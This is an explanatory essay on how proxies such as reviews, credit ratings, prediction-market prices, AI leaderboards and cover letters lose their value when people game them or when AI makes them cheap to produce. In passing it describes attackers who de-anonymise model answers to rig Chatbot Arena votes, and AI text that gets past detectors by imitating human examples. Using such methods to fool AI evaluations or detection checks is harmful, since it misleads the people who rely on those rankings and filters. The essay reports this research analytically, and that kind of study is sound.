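When a regulator relies on market prices, disclosing what it knows can make those prices more or less useful. Bond and colleagues recommend that the regulator reveal its own information, because traders in their model already know the bank's condition and the regulator's only problem is interpreting the price. But when each trader knows only a little, revealing the regulator's information can make prices less informative, because traders no longer benefit from officials acting on information not yet in the price. Announcing the policy's goal helps, because it removes a source of risk without revealing anything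 about the bank.

### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas made a more general version of this argument in 1976. Governments at the time used large statistical models, fitted to past data, to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people's decisions depend on the policies they expect, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. For example, past data might show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. If a government then keeps inflation high to reduce unemployment, workers and firms will come to expect the inflation and raise wages and prices to match, and unemployment may not fall.

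This resembles Goodhart's law, but Lucas also explained why such relationships break down and recommended modeling the things that stay the same when policy changes. In the credit example, the bank's first estimate, a weight of 1, was correct for borrowers who had no reason to game, but the bank mistakenly treated it as a fixed fact about borrowers. The weight that best fits the data changes with the policy, but the spreads of reliability and gaming ability don't. A bank that knew both spreads could have calculated the weight of 0.59 without trial and error.

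These quantities are hard to learn because data from before the bank used the score contain no gaming. The bank has to see how borrowers respond when the reward changes, and the best way to do that is an experiment. Frankel and Kartik report that Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight used a field experiment to show the value of estimating a decision rule that allows for manipulation.

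### What lets a proxy survive

Gaming that raises every rating equally is harmless only if the scale has room for the increase. If every hotel gains a star on a scale that stops at five, hotels that deserve 4 stars and hotels that deserve 5 both end up with 5, and no correction to the ratings can separate them.

When gaming is unequal, it matters whether good or bad candidates do more of it. In the example where gaming had a variance of 2, if the correlation between value and gaming is 0.5 instead of zero, the score's correlation with value is 0.73, slightly higher than before anyone gamed. If the correlation between value and gaming is −0.5, the score's correlation with value falls to 0.18. Frankel and Kartik expect pupils with better schooling to have better access to test preparation, which helps a test remain a useful measure of academic preparation, whether or not the test is fair. They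 consider the opposite plausible for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. For the same reason, a costly signal can remain informative at high stakes, as long as it is easier for better candidates to produce.

Sometimes the ability to raise the score is part of what the user wants to know. A student who can work hard for an entrance exam may also work hard at college. When each trait in the model has a variance of 1, the advice to underweight the score reverses once this ability makes up more than about 38 percent of what the college cares about. A firm that wants its employees to produce more also has reason to reward output strongly, even if that makes output a poorer guide to their talent.

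A proxy also tracks value better when nobody with power over the outcome acts on it. Siemroth, an economist at the University of Essex, lists elections and project deadlines among the things that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have forecast successfully. Nobody cancels an election because one candidate is ahead in the betting, but a company might send extra staff to every project with poor odds. Traders who expect the extra staff will bet that the project will finish on time, and managers may take the improved odds as a sign that it never needed help.

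## Faked reviews, bought ratings and manipulated markets

Researchers usually have to guess which reviews are fake, but He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, watched Amazon sellers buy them. The sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". According to the paper's 2021 draft, about 23 groups were active on an average day in 2020, each with some 16,000 members and 568 new requests.

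Reviewers bought a seller's product on Amazon, posted a five-star review and got their money back from the seller through PayPal. About 15 percent of sellers' offers also included a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the reviewers had bought the product, Amazon marked their reviews as verified purchases. Sellers asked for long reviews with photos and usually wanted reviewers to wait ten days before posting.

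To avoid detection, sellers gave out search terms and a photo of the product instead of a link. Research assistants used these to find about 1,500 of the products on Amazon. The first and last Facebook posts about a product showed roughly when its seller started and stopped buying reviews, so He and colleagues could compare ratings and sales before, during and after each campaign.

During the paid-review campaigns, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20. The reviews may not have caused the whole increase in sales, because many sellers also cut prices and advertised more, and some of the extra customers were the paid reviewers.

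*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, finds that bought reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16 percent. The paper isolates this effect using a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had bought reviews just before or during the purge got little for their money, so their products served as a comparison group for those of sellers who bought at other times.

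Amazon eventually deleted 43 percent of the reviews of products whose sellers had bought reviews, compared with 23 percent for competing products. But the average deleted review had been online for more than 100 days, while half of the review-buying campaigns lasted six days or less, so most sellers had already made their extra sales by the time Amazon acted.

### Telling deception from advertising

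A seller who buys reviews may still have a good product. Few people want to buy something without reviews, and a good seller has more to gain from early sales because satisfied customers come back. The economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed in 2006 that good sellers may therefore buy more fake reviews than bad sellers do, in which case the fake reviews make ratings more informative. Customers who buy after such a campaign should be pleased, whereas they should be disappointed if sellers are using fake reviews to hide poor quality.

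The share of one-star reviews rose from about 8.5 percent to more than 13 percent in the weeks after sellers stopped buying reviews, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Amazon’s Fake Review Response 94 Days Too Late?* Part of this rise may have occurred because paid reviews no longer diluted the honest ones. For example, if half of the reviews during a campaign are paid five-star reviews, and 8.5 percent of all reviews give one star, then 17 percent of the honest reviews give one star. The one-star share would double when the buying stopped, even if customers felt no differently about the product.

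Comparing ratings after a campaign with those from the weeks before it avoids this problem, as long as the seller had not bought reviews earlier. New reviews averaged about 4.3 stars before the campaigns and 4.1 stars eight weeks after they ended. Products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, which should have benefited most from honest promotion, did especially badly. Two months after their sellers stopped buying reviews, more than 20 percent of their new ratings were one star.

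An inflated rating can also earn a decent product some angry reviews by raising expectations. But Sherry He and colleagues found that one-star reviews of products with inflated ratings focused more on quality than other one-star reviews did, which suggests that many of these products really were poor. Either way, the rating misled the people who relied on it. How much they lost depends on what they would have bought otherwise.

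### What fake reviews cost shoppers

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) estimated this loss with a model of how shoppers choose among the 1,500 products and their close competitors. The paper separated misinformation, where fake reviews make bad products look good, from mistrust, where shoppers who know that fakes exist also discount honest ratings. In a survey, shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but could rarely tell which products had them. Reading the reviews didn't help, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*.

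Fake reviews raised products' ratings by an average of 0.7 stars. Products with fake reviews sold about 25 percent more units than they would have in a market without fakes, while honest competitors sold about 4 percent fewer. Shoppers lost an average of $0.15, or 0.68 percent, according to the draft's main results, although its introduction gives $0.24. If fake reviews had only made shoppers trust ratings less, shoppers would have been slightly better off, because honest sellers who can't stand out by their ratings have to compete on price.

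*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, by Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, estimated a much larger loss, $0.12 for each dollar spent, from an experiment in which 10,000 people in Britain chose among five equally priced products on a site that resembled Amazon. Participants saw the fakes on a page with only those five products, and sellers could not change their prices. In Gandhi and colleagues' sample, about five sixths of the units sold came from honest sellers, who cut their prices in response to the fakes. The two figures are therefore compatible, since a fake review can be costly to someone it misleads even if the average shopper loses little.

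A seller who buys a review refunds the product's price and the sales tax, while Amazon keeps its commission. Each review therefore costs the seller roughly the cost of making the product plus a quarter of its price, or about $15.50 for a $30 product that costs $8 to make. Most of the sellers who bought reviews could recover the cost within a few quarters. Among products whose sellers hadn't bought reviews, only about half would have broken even within two years if they had, partly because these products already had more and better reviews.

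It is less clear whether Amazon gains from fake reviews. The text of the 2024 draft concludes that it gains slightly, but the accompanying table shows that its revenue would be about 1 percent higher if there were no fakes and shoppers knew it. If Amazon removed the fakes quietly and shoppers stayed suspicious, its revenue would fall by about 0.8 percent. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) now concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. Even so, Amazon benefits from policing reviews only to the extent that shoppers notice.

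### AI-written reviews

The Facebook sellers paid people to write reviews, but language models can now write them almost for free. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones. Participants were right 50.8 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. General-purpose language models did no better and took most reviews for real, whereas people were too suspicious of positive ones.

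Software designed to detect AI writing does far better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on texts that included 200 Amazon reviews and 100 restaurant reviews from before 2020, and AI-written counterparts. For a random pair of one human-written and one AI-written review, the best detector, Pangram, rated the AI-written one as more likely to be artificial over 99 percent of the time.

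Newer models can still get past these detectors if they have examples of human writing to imitate. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three detectors on 500-word passages. The detectors missed at most 1 percent of AI text written from a simple prompt, but 10 to 18 percent when the model had first seen five passages by the author it was imitating. Reviews are usually shorter, which may change these rates, but a seller can copy examples from any product page.

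AI detection also checks whether a person wrote a review, which is only a proxy for whether the review is honest. The Facebook reviews would have passed, since people wrote them. A guest who struggles with English may use AI to describe a real stay, and a platform that deletes the result loses an honest review. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that detectors could not consistently distinguish academic reviews that people wrote and AI polished from reviews that AI wrote entirely.

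On Amazon, most of the cost of a fake review was the purchase, which a language model doesn't reduce, so AI makes the most difference on sites where anyone can post. Platforms can also look at who posts. In 2022, He, Hollenbeck, Proserpio and two colleagues showed that products with bought reviews tend to share reviewers, so platforms can identify those products without reading the reviews.

Trustpilot (2026), a review site where people can rate any business, reported that it removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025. They made up 11 percent of all submissions, up from 7 percent the year before. The company attributes the rise to growth and better detection. The figure excludes fakes the company missed, so the site could have become either more or less reliable.

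Platforms can also amplify fake reviews by accident. Amazon now shows shoppers an AI-written summary of each product's reviews. According to *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, the summaries draw too heavily on fake reviews, and products likely to have such reviews rose in sales rank after Amazon introduced the feature.

### Enforcement and public warnings

A US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned buying and selling fake reviews since October 2024, with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation. In December 2025 the agency sent warning letters to ten companies. A fine of that size for each review would make buying them unprofitable for sellers who expect to get caught, but many of the Amazon sellers were in China.

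A British law in force since April 2025 bans fake reviews, undisclosed paid reviews, misleading star ratings and the hiding of negative reviews. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In July 2025 it checked more than 100 businesses' websites and found that over half might be breaking the rules, according to Mondaq's *CMA Steps Up Enforcement On Fake And Misleading Reviews*.

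In March 2026 the CMA opened investigations into five companies. It is examining, among other things, whether the car marketplace Autotrader left out one-star reviews and whether the delivery service Just Eat inflated some restaurants' ratings. It had made no finding against any of the five when it opened the cases. A detector of fake text would not reveal either suspected practice, because both concern how companies handle reviews from real customers.

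Emma Cochrane, who heads the CMA's consumer protection work, reported in *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) that the agency had settled seven cases under the new law by mid-October, with fines of more than £11.8 million since April. None of the seven seems to have been about reviews, since Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CMA Uses New Consumer Powers To Fine Firms £6 Million* (2026) counts seven settlements among the eight pricing investigations.

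Platforms can punish businesses faster than regulators can. Yelp puts a "Consumer Alert" on the page of a business that it suspects of manipulating reviews and usually leaves it there for about 90 days. Scripps News reports that researchers at George Mason University found that these businesses' reputations suffered and customers trusted them less. The alert is a stronger deterrent than deleting the reviews, which only takes away what the business bought. It also informs customers, but it could seriously damage a business that Yelp wrongly suspects.

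### Credit ratings that issuers paid for

Unlike Amazon sellers, who have to hide their payments to reviewers, companies and banks that issue bonds pay openly for their credit ratings. A credit rating is a proxy for the risk that investors will not get their money back, and AAA is the safest grade. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began to charge issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors still paid S&P, but rose to match them once issuers paid both agencies. The increase was concentrated among bonds that brought higher fees or were of lower quality.

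In the years before 2008, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on each pool in layers called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first and reach the top one only after the others are wiped out, so the top tranche can be much safer than the average mortgage. Banks then pooled the riskier tranches from many of these deals into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which had AAA tranches of their own.

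The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA from 2000 to 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Downgraded securities can still pay in full, however, and Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated that AAA mortgage securities issued without government backing had lost an average of 2.3 percent by the end of 2013. That is too much for the safest grade, but far less than one might expect from the downgrades. Their figure excludes CDOs, which did much worse.

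One explanation for inflated credit ratings is ratings shopping, in which an issuer asks several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pays only the agency with the most favorable one. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. If agencies' errors are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero, the more favorable of two opinions is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the most favorable of three by 0.85. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp pointed out in 2009 that complex securities make shopping more rewarding, because agencies disagree about them more.

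Ratings shopping alone does not explain the evidence on CDOs, however. John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yongjun Tang found that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a single AAA rating. If shopping were the only problem, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer, since their issuers had no unfavorable opinion to hide. The researchers also found that an agency tended to depart from its own model in the issuer's favor when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which means that agencies competed for business by matching each other's leniency.

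The alternative explanation is that the agencies' models were wrong. Consider a pool of ten loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and a top tranche that loses money only if at least four default. If defaults are independent, this happens about 0.1 percent of the time. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a national housing slump, and each loan has a 30 percent chance of default in a slump and a 2.2 percent chance otherwise. Each loan's overall chance of default is still about 5 percent, but the top tranche now loses money 3.5 percent of the time, about 34 times as often. An agency could therefore estimate each loan's risk correctly and still badly underestimate the tranche's risk by assuming that defaults are independent.

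People with no reason to overrate the securities made this kind of mistake too. Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen describe a 2005 analysis in which the investment bank Lehman Brothers correctly predicted heavy losses on subprime mortgages if house prices fell sharply, but gave that scenario a probability of only 5 percent. Several large banks also kept AAA tranches of their own CDOs and lost huge sums on them. They would probably not have kept them if they had known the ratings were false.

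The agencies did not always follow their models, so model error cannot fully explain the bad ratings. Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often approved a larger AAA tranche than its main model justified. The adjustments were largest where the model-based AAA tranche was smallest, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. A mistaken view of house prices may explain most of the bad ratings on ordinary mortgage securities, but there is good evidence that the agencies also relaxed their own rules on CDOs for the customers who paid them.

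### Manipulated prediction markets

Someone who wants to mislead the public can also try to move a price directly. In a prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if a candidate wins an election, so people read a price of 60 cents as a 60 percent chance of victory. A supporter could buy contracts to make the candidate look stronger.

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that manipulators can make market prices more accurate. Their model adds a trader who wants the price at a certain level. If the other traders know that level, they allow for it and the price is unaffected on average. If they don't, the manipulator acts like one of Black's noise traders, and others can profit by finding out what the contract is really worth.

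Suppose a poll that would reveal the true odds costs $5,000, and a trader can buy or sell 100,000 contracts before the price adjusts. If the price is usually wrong by 2 cents, trading on the poll earns $2,000, so nobody commissions it. If manipulation raises the usual error to 10 cents, trading on it earns $10,000. More traders then do research, and the price may end up closer to the truth than it would have been without manipulation. This can happen only if good information is available and the people who have it can afford to outbet the manipulator.

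Early tests suggested that markets were hard to manipulate. Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them before the race, with little effect on the final odds. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made random trades in a small market on the 2000 US presidential election, and prices soon returned to their earlier levels. In a laboratory market, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter gave half of the traders a bonus for pushing the price up. The other traders knew this and adjusted for it, and prices were about as accurate as without the bonus.

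Later tests showed that manipulation can distort prediction markets. Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and David Porter gave manipulators in a laboratory market plenty of money and no goal except to mislead, and the manipulators destroyed the market's ability to inform forecasters. In 2025 Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi reported an experiment in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. They moved prices at random and could still detect the effect 60 days later, although it had partly faded. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders, more volume, and an outside source of probabilities for comparison.

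This is consistent with Hanson and Oprea's argument, because correcting a price in a small play-money market earns almost nothing, so nobody bothers. But prices can also stay wrong in markets that use real money. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found that one trader on the betting site Intrade placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks of the 2012 presidential campaign, and lost millions of dollars. Barack Obama's chances were several points lower on Intrade than on the larger exchange Betfair, a gap that other traders should have closed.

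Outsiders often can't tell a manipulator from someone who knows more than they do. In October 2024 a French trader bet more than $30 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency. The trader had commissioned polls that asked people how their neighbors would vote, but many people suspected an attempt to influence the election. The trader won about $85 million.

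Polymarket's trading volume is easier to fake than its prices. Allen Sirolly and colleagues at Columbia University looked for wash trading by identifying groups of accounts that traded mostly with one another and rarely held a position for long. In a paper released in November 2025, they estimated that wash trading made up about a quarter of the site's volume over roughly three years. The share was nearly 60 percent in December 2024, fell below 5 percent by May 2025 and rose to about 20 percent in October. Trading was free, and many users hoped that the company would reward active accounts with its own cryptocurrency.

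Trading with oneself does not have to move the price, so this is not evidence that Polymarket's forecasts are wrong. But people use volume to judge how much to trust a price. If half the trades in a market are fake, the price is easier to manipulate than its volume suggests.

### Votes on AI models

Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI models, scores each model using people's votes. A user types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the user picks the better answer. The scores work like chess ratings, so a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 percent of their contests.

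In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined 2 million of these contests and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a random error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model, which received scores of 1,052 and 1,069.

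Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the contests, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30 percent. When the researchers trained a model on such data, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it did no better on a test of general knowledge. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

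The operators, a group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that any company could submit models for private testing and that they had described the practice publicly since March 2024. They also argued that a lucky result in private testing would not last, because a published score eventually depends on new votes cast after the release. They rejected the proposal to publish the scores of every private version, arguing that the public can't use those models.

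New votes can correct a ranking inflated by luck, but they don't help if a company picks the version that best suits voters' tastes, because new voters will like it too. Meta had entered a chatty, emoji-filled version of Llama 4 Maverick, which reached second place. The version it released came in 32nd. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

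Outsiders can also rig the leaderboard's votes. In 2025, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could identify which model wrote an anonymous answer more than 95 percent of the time, and could change the ranking with about a thousand votes. They worked with the operators on defenses that make such attacks harder. In May 2025, the leaderboard also began correcting for length and formatting by default, so models gain less from long answers with many headings.

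The project is now a company called Arena, which investors valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026. It began selling evaluations to AI developers in September 2025, and within four months these sales were running at about $30 million a year. Developers can't buy a rank outright, because users still cast the votes. But Arena, which now earns its money from the companies it ranks, decides how many versions a developer may test and how much of the data it gets to see.

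## Technological change that makes signals uninformative

A job applicant who uses a chatbot to write a cover letter usually breaks no rule, unlike the Amazon sellers who bought reviews. But if every applicant does it, employers lose one way to tell good candidates from bad ones.

### How a costly signal works

The American economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why employers can learn from a signal that is of no use to them in itself. His main example was education, but the argument also applies to job applications. It requires only that the signal be harder for less able people to produce than for more able ones.

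Suppose all the freelancers on a website find work, and half of them are able. Employers pay $12 for a job if they think the freelancer is able and $10 otherwise. Writing a proposal tailored to the job takes an able freelancer $1 worth of time, while the others need $3 worth because they struggle to work out what the employer wants. Since the proposal raises pay by $2, only able freelancers write one, and employers are right to think that anyone who does is able.

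Now suppose a new tool cuts the cost of tailoring a proposal to 10 cents for everyone. All the freelancers send tailored proposals, so employers can't tell them apart and pay everyone the average, $11. Nobody gains by stopping, because employers would assume that a freelancer who sent a generic proposal was one of the less able and pay $10.

The signal would still work if the tool cut the cost to 10 cents for able freelancers but left it above $2 for the others, so a low cost alone is not a problem. Losing the signal also has an upside, since the time spent on proposals produced nothing. After costs, all freelancers now earn $10.90, whereas able ones used to earn $11 and the others $10. The example leaves out hiring decisions, and losing the signal does more harm when employers need the information to decide whom to hire.

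### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to such a signal on Freelancer.com, a large freelance marketplace, using coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the median proposal had 79 words, and most workers sent theirs within two minutes of opening the job post.

To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about each proposal. Five of them, which counted double, were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood the goal of the task. The other four covered general qualities such as grammar and relevant experience. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. In a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers'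 scores differed from each other.

Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $26. In the spring and summer of 2024, the same increase helped only as much as a $15 cut. Scores had also become more spread out, so the effect of a single point fell by a larger proportion, almost two thirds.

Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to value tailoring. Among hired workers, each extra point for tailoring was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. In 2024 there was no such relationship. The 2024 sample is much smaller, with 1,659 hires compared with 8,185, but its margin of error is narrow enough to rule out an association as large as the earlier one.

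In 2024, workers who spent longer on their applications were still more likely to do well, but employers couldn't see how long anyone had spent. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the ones that took longer scored lower. Employers therefore still seem to have been paying a little extra for tailoring when it no longer predicted how the job would go.

### A simulated market without proposals

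Galdin and Silbert also estimated a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Employers had to choose mainly by price, and able workers tend to require higher pay. Reputation helped little because it and the other visible characteristics explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

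These percentages describe a hypothetical market, not the people employers hired after 2022. The simulation assumes that proposals become worthless and nothing else changes, but employers still gave tailoring some weight in 2024, and AI has changed coding work too. The model also estimates ability indirectly, from workers' bids and the time they spent on proposals, assuming that able workers find this effort easier. If some able workers were too busy to write careful proposals, the model probably overstates how much employers learned from proposals.

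Even in the simulation, the total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1 percent. Workers lost 4 percent, mostly because wages fell by 5 percent. Employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires. As in the example with the $12 job, workers also saved the effort of writing proposals. The harm therefore falls mainly on able workers. It could grow over time if people put less effort into acquiring skills they can't demonstrate. The model leaves out this possibility because it treats ability as fixed.

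### Evidence from other studies

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies a single event on the same platform. On 19 April 2023, without warning, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that generates a proposal. Using the button raised a worker's chance of hearing back from the employer by about half, from a base of 7 percent. This estimate is imprecise, however, and the benefit of having access to the button faded after two months. Workers whose earlier proposals were the most generic improved the most.

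Across the market, the link between tailoring a proposal and hearing back weakened by 51 percent, and the link to getting an offer by 79 percent. Yet workers used the button for only 17 percent of proposals. Employers couldn't see which ones, so they had reason to discount every tailored proposal, including those people had written themselves. The share of jobs that led to a hire did not change.

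Both of these studies rely on one platform for short freelance jobs. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports an experiment on applications for ordinary entry-level jobs. In the experiment, 137 students in the Netherlands wrote cover letters to one of four large companies, and a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies, who didn't know about the two groups, gave the ChatGPT group's letters higher grades, and weaker applicants gained the most. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview students from the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT had improved standard parts such as the introduction, while recruiters cared more about clarity and the applicant's motivation.

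The students used ChatGPT 3.5 in the spring of 2024, so a current AI model might do better on motivation. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters could not tell which letters applicants had written with AI. Recruiters who were told which ones these were gave higher marks to the best letters written without it. Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate, again with a model, that AI-assisted letters make matching workers to jobs up to 0.8 percent less efficient.

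In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) examined signals that a chatbot can't produce on demand, such as degrees and past ratings. They followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from 2021 to March 2026 and estimated how much each part of a worker's profile contributed to demand for that worker. In the job categories most exposed to AI, such as translation, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8 percent compared with unexposed categories, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent.

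The 7.8 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the contributions add up to predicted demand, and demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7 percent, so some contributions had to fall. Comparing workers with strong and weak profiles gives better evidence. By the last year of the study, the demand advantage of strong profiles had shrunk by about 10 percent more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones. Demand had also shifted further toward cheaper workers.

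Siddiq and Zhang argue that AI narrows the differences in the work itself. If a mediocre translator with AI delivers nearly the same text as an excellent one, clients have little reason to pay more for the excellent translator. A degree may still indicate skill as well as it did before, but skill matters less to the buyer. Tailored proposals, by contrast, stopped indicating who would do the job well.

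All three studies of written applications found that AI makes them less informative, and both studies that compared strong and weak writers found that weak writers improved most. None found evidence that hiring broke down. Price matters more in both the Upwork results and Galdin and Silbert's simulation.

### What could replace the cover letter

Employers on Freelancer.com turned first to work history. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth $28 to employers before ChatGPT and $46 in 2024. Cui and colleagues found a smaller shift. A worker's ranking, which is based on past reviews, became 5 percent more predictive of interviews but no more predictive of offers. But on Upwork, reputation came to matter less where AI can do much of the work. Ratings also tend to inflate, and some people buy them. A market that relies on work history is also hard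 for newcomers to enter. In Galdin and Silbert's later sample, 84 percent of applicants had applied at least once without any previous hire on the platform.

Tests are open to newcomers, but applicants can use AI on a test they take at home, just as they can on a cover letter. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live interviews and tests, or hiring someone for the first 10 percent of a job before deciding on the rest. The trial seems likely to stay useful the longest, because it measures the work the employer wants to buy. A worker who uses AI during the trial will presumably use it afterwards too. But trials only suit jobs that can be divided, and an employer can't offer one to each of 60 applicants.

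AI may make live interviews cheaper. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes a study by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each of 70,000 job applicants. The AI interviews resulted in 12 percent more job offers and 17 percent higher retention after 30 days. But applicants can also use AI to suggest answers during a remote interview, so the advantage of remote interviews may not last.

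The economist Judd Kessler, writing in Knowledge at Wharton, recommends signals that use up something AI can't supply. A former boss who writes a reference vouches for the candidate even if AI drafted the text. In an experiment by Kessler and Sara Heller, giving young people a recommendation letter from their summer job supervisor raised their employment over the next year by 4.5 percent. But references, like ratings, can become inflated because a candid one hurts someone the writer knows. Kessler also points out that an applicant who spends an hour having coffee with an employee can't spend that hour on another employer. The meeting shows interest in the job more than ability, and it favors people who live nearby and have time to spare.

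Charging for applications would deter people who expect to be turned down, even though a fee doesn't meet Spence's condition because it costs able and less able applicants the same. With a fee of $2, a $100 job is worth applying for only if the applicant sees at least a 2 percent chance of getting it. In 2023, Freelancer.com sold members 50 bids a month for $4.99 or 100 for $8.95, or 10 cents or less per bid. The average bid had about a 0.5 percent chance of an offer, so even on a $100 job it was worth about 50 cents, and the price discouraged hardly anyone.

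Application fees should remain a useful signal because AI can't make them easier to pay, but they are harder on poor applicants. A strict limit on the number of applications avoids that problem. Since 2006, the American Economic Association has let job-seeking economists send a special signal of interest to only two employers, and this scarcity makes each signal meaningful.

### Publication counts

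Universities and funders often treat the number of papers a researcher has published as a sign of ability. Writing a paper used to take so long that few people could produce many. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that this limit also protected arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in the eight years to September 2024, when they reached 20,569. They roughly doubled again in the next two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026.

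On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its rules and moderation. According to The Insider (2026), volunteer moderators increasingly see papers with little content and work split across several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submits many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Rejected papers therefore also count toward the limit.

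The cap may save moderators' time, but it will do little to make publication counts more informative. Few researchers write 24 papers a year, and a co-authored paper counts only against the person who uploads it. Five colleagues who list one another as authors on every paper could each add 120 papers a year to their records.

Another arXiv rule comes closer to meeting Spence's condition. Authors who submit unchecked AI output can be suspended for a year (CERN Courier, 2026), so careless papers are riskier to submit than careful ones. But arXiv requires incontrovertible evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist, so careless authors can avoid suspension by removing the obvious mistakes.

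The submission figures alone don't show that publication counts have become a worse guide to ability. AI also speeds up good research, so some of the additional papers may be valuable. Settling the question would require checking whether researchers with many recent papers are as likely to do important work as prolific researchers used to be. This is harder than checking whether a freelancer finished a job, and it will take years.

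### Valuable goods with a price of zero

The technology that made cover letters less informative also gives people free translations, explanations and advice. These can be very useful even though their price is zero, so price can understate their value. A tailored proposal has the opposite problem, because it still looks impressive when it no longer indicates anything.

Gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up the market value of the final goods and services a country produces, misses most of the value people get from free digital services. Suppose a household used to spend $200 on a navigation device and road maps, and now uses a free app that works better. Its spending falls by $200, although it is better off. Statisticians adjust for falling prices of things that people still buy, but a free app has no sales to adjust. Advertising often funds such apps, and it enters GDP mainly through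 the prices of the advertised products.

In a 2019 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure the missing value with choice experiments. Each participant chose between keeping a digital service and giving it up for a randomly chosen sum. The share of people who accept each sum shows how much the service is worth to the typical user. In the Facebook experiment, one participant in 200 could actually receive the money in return for a month off the site, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

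People asked for much larger sums to give up whole categories of services, though these choices were hypothetical. In 2017 the median American would have wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $3,648 to go without online maps. Brynjolfsson and four colleagues later calculated that counting the benefits of Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth from 2004.

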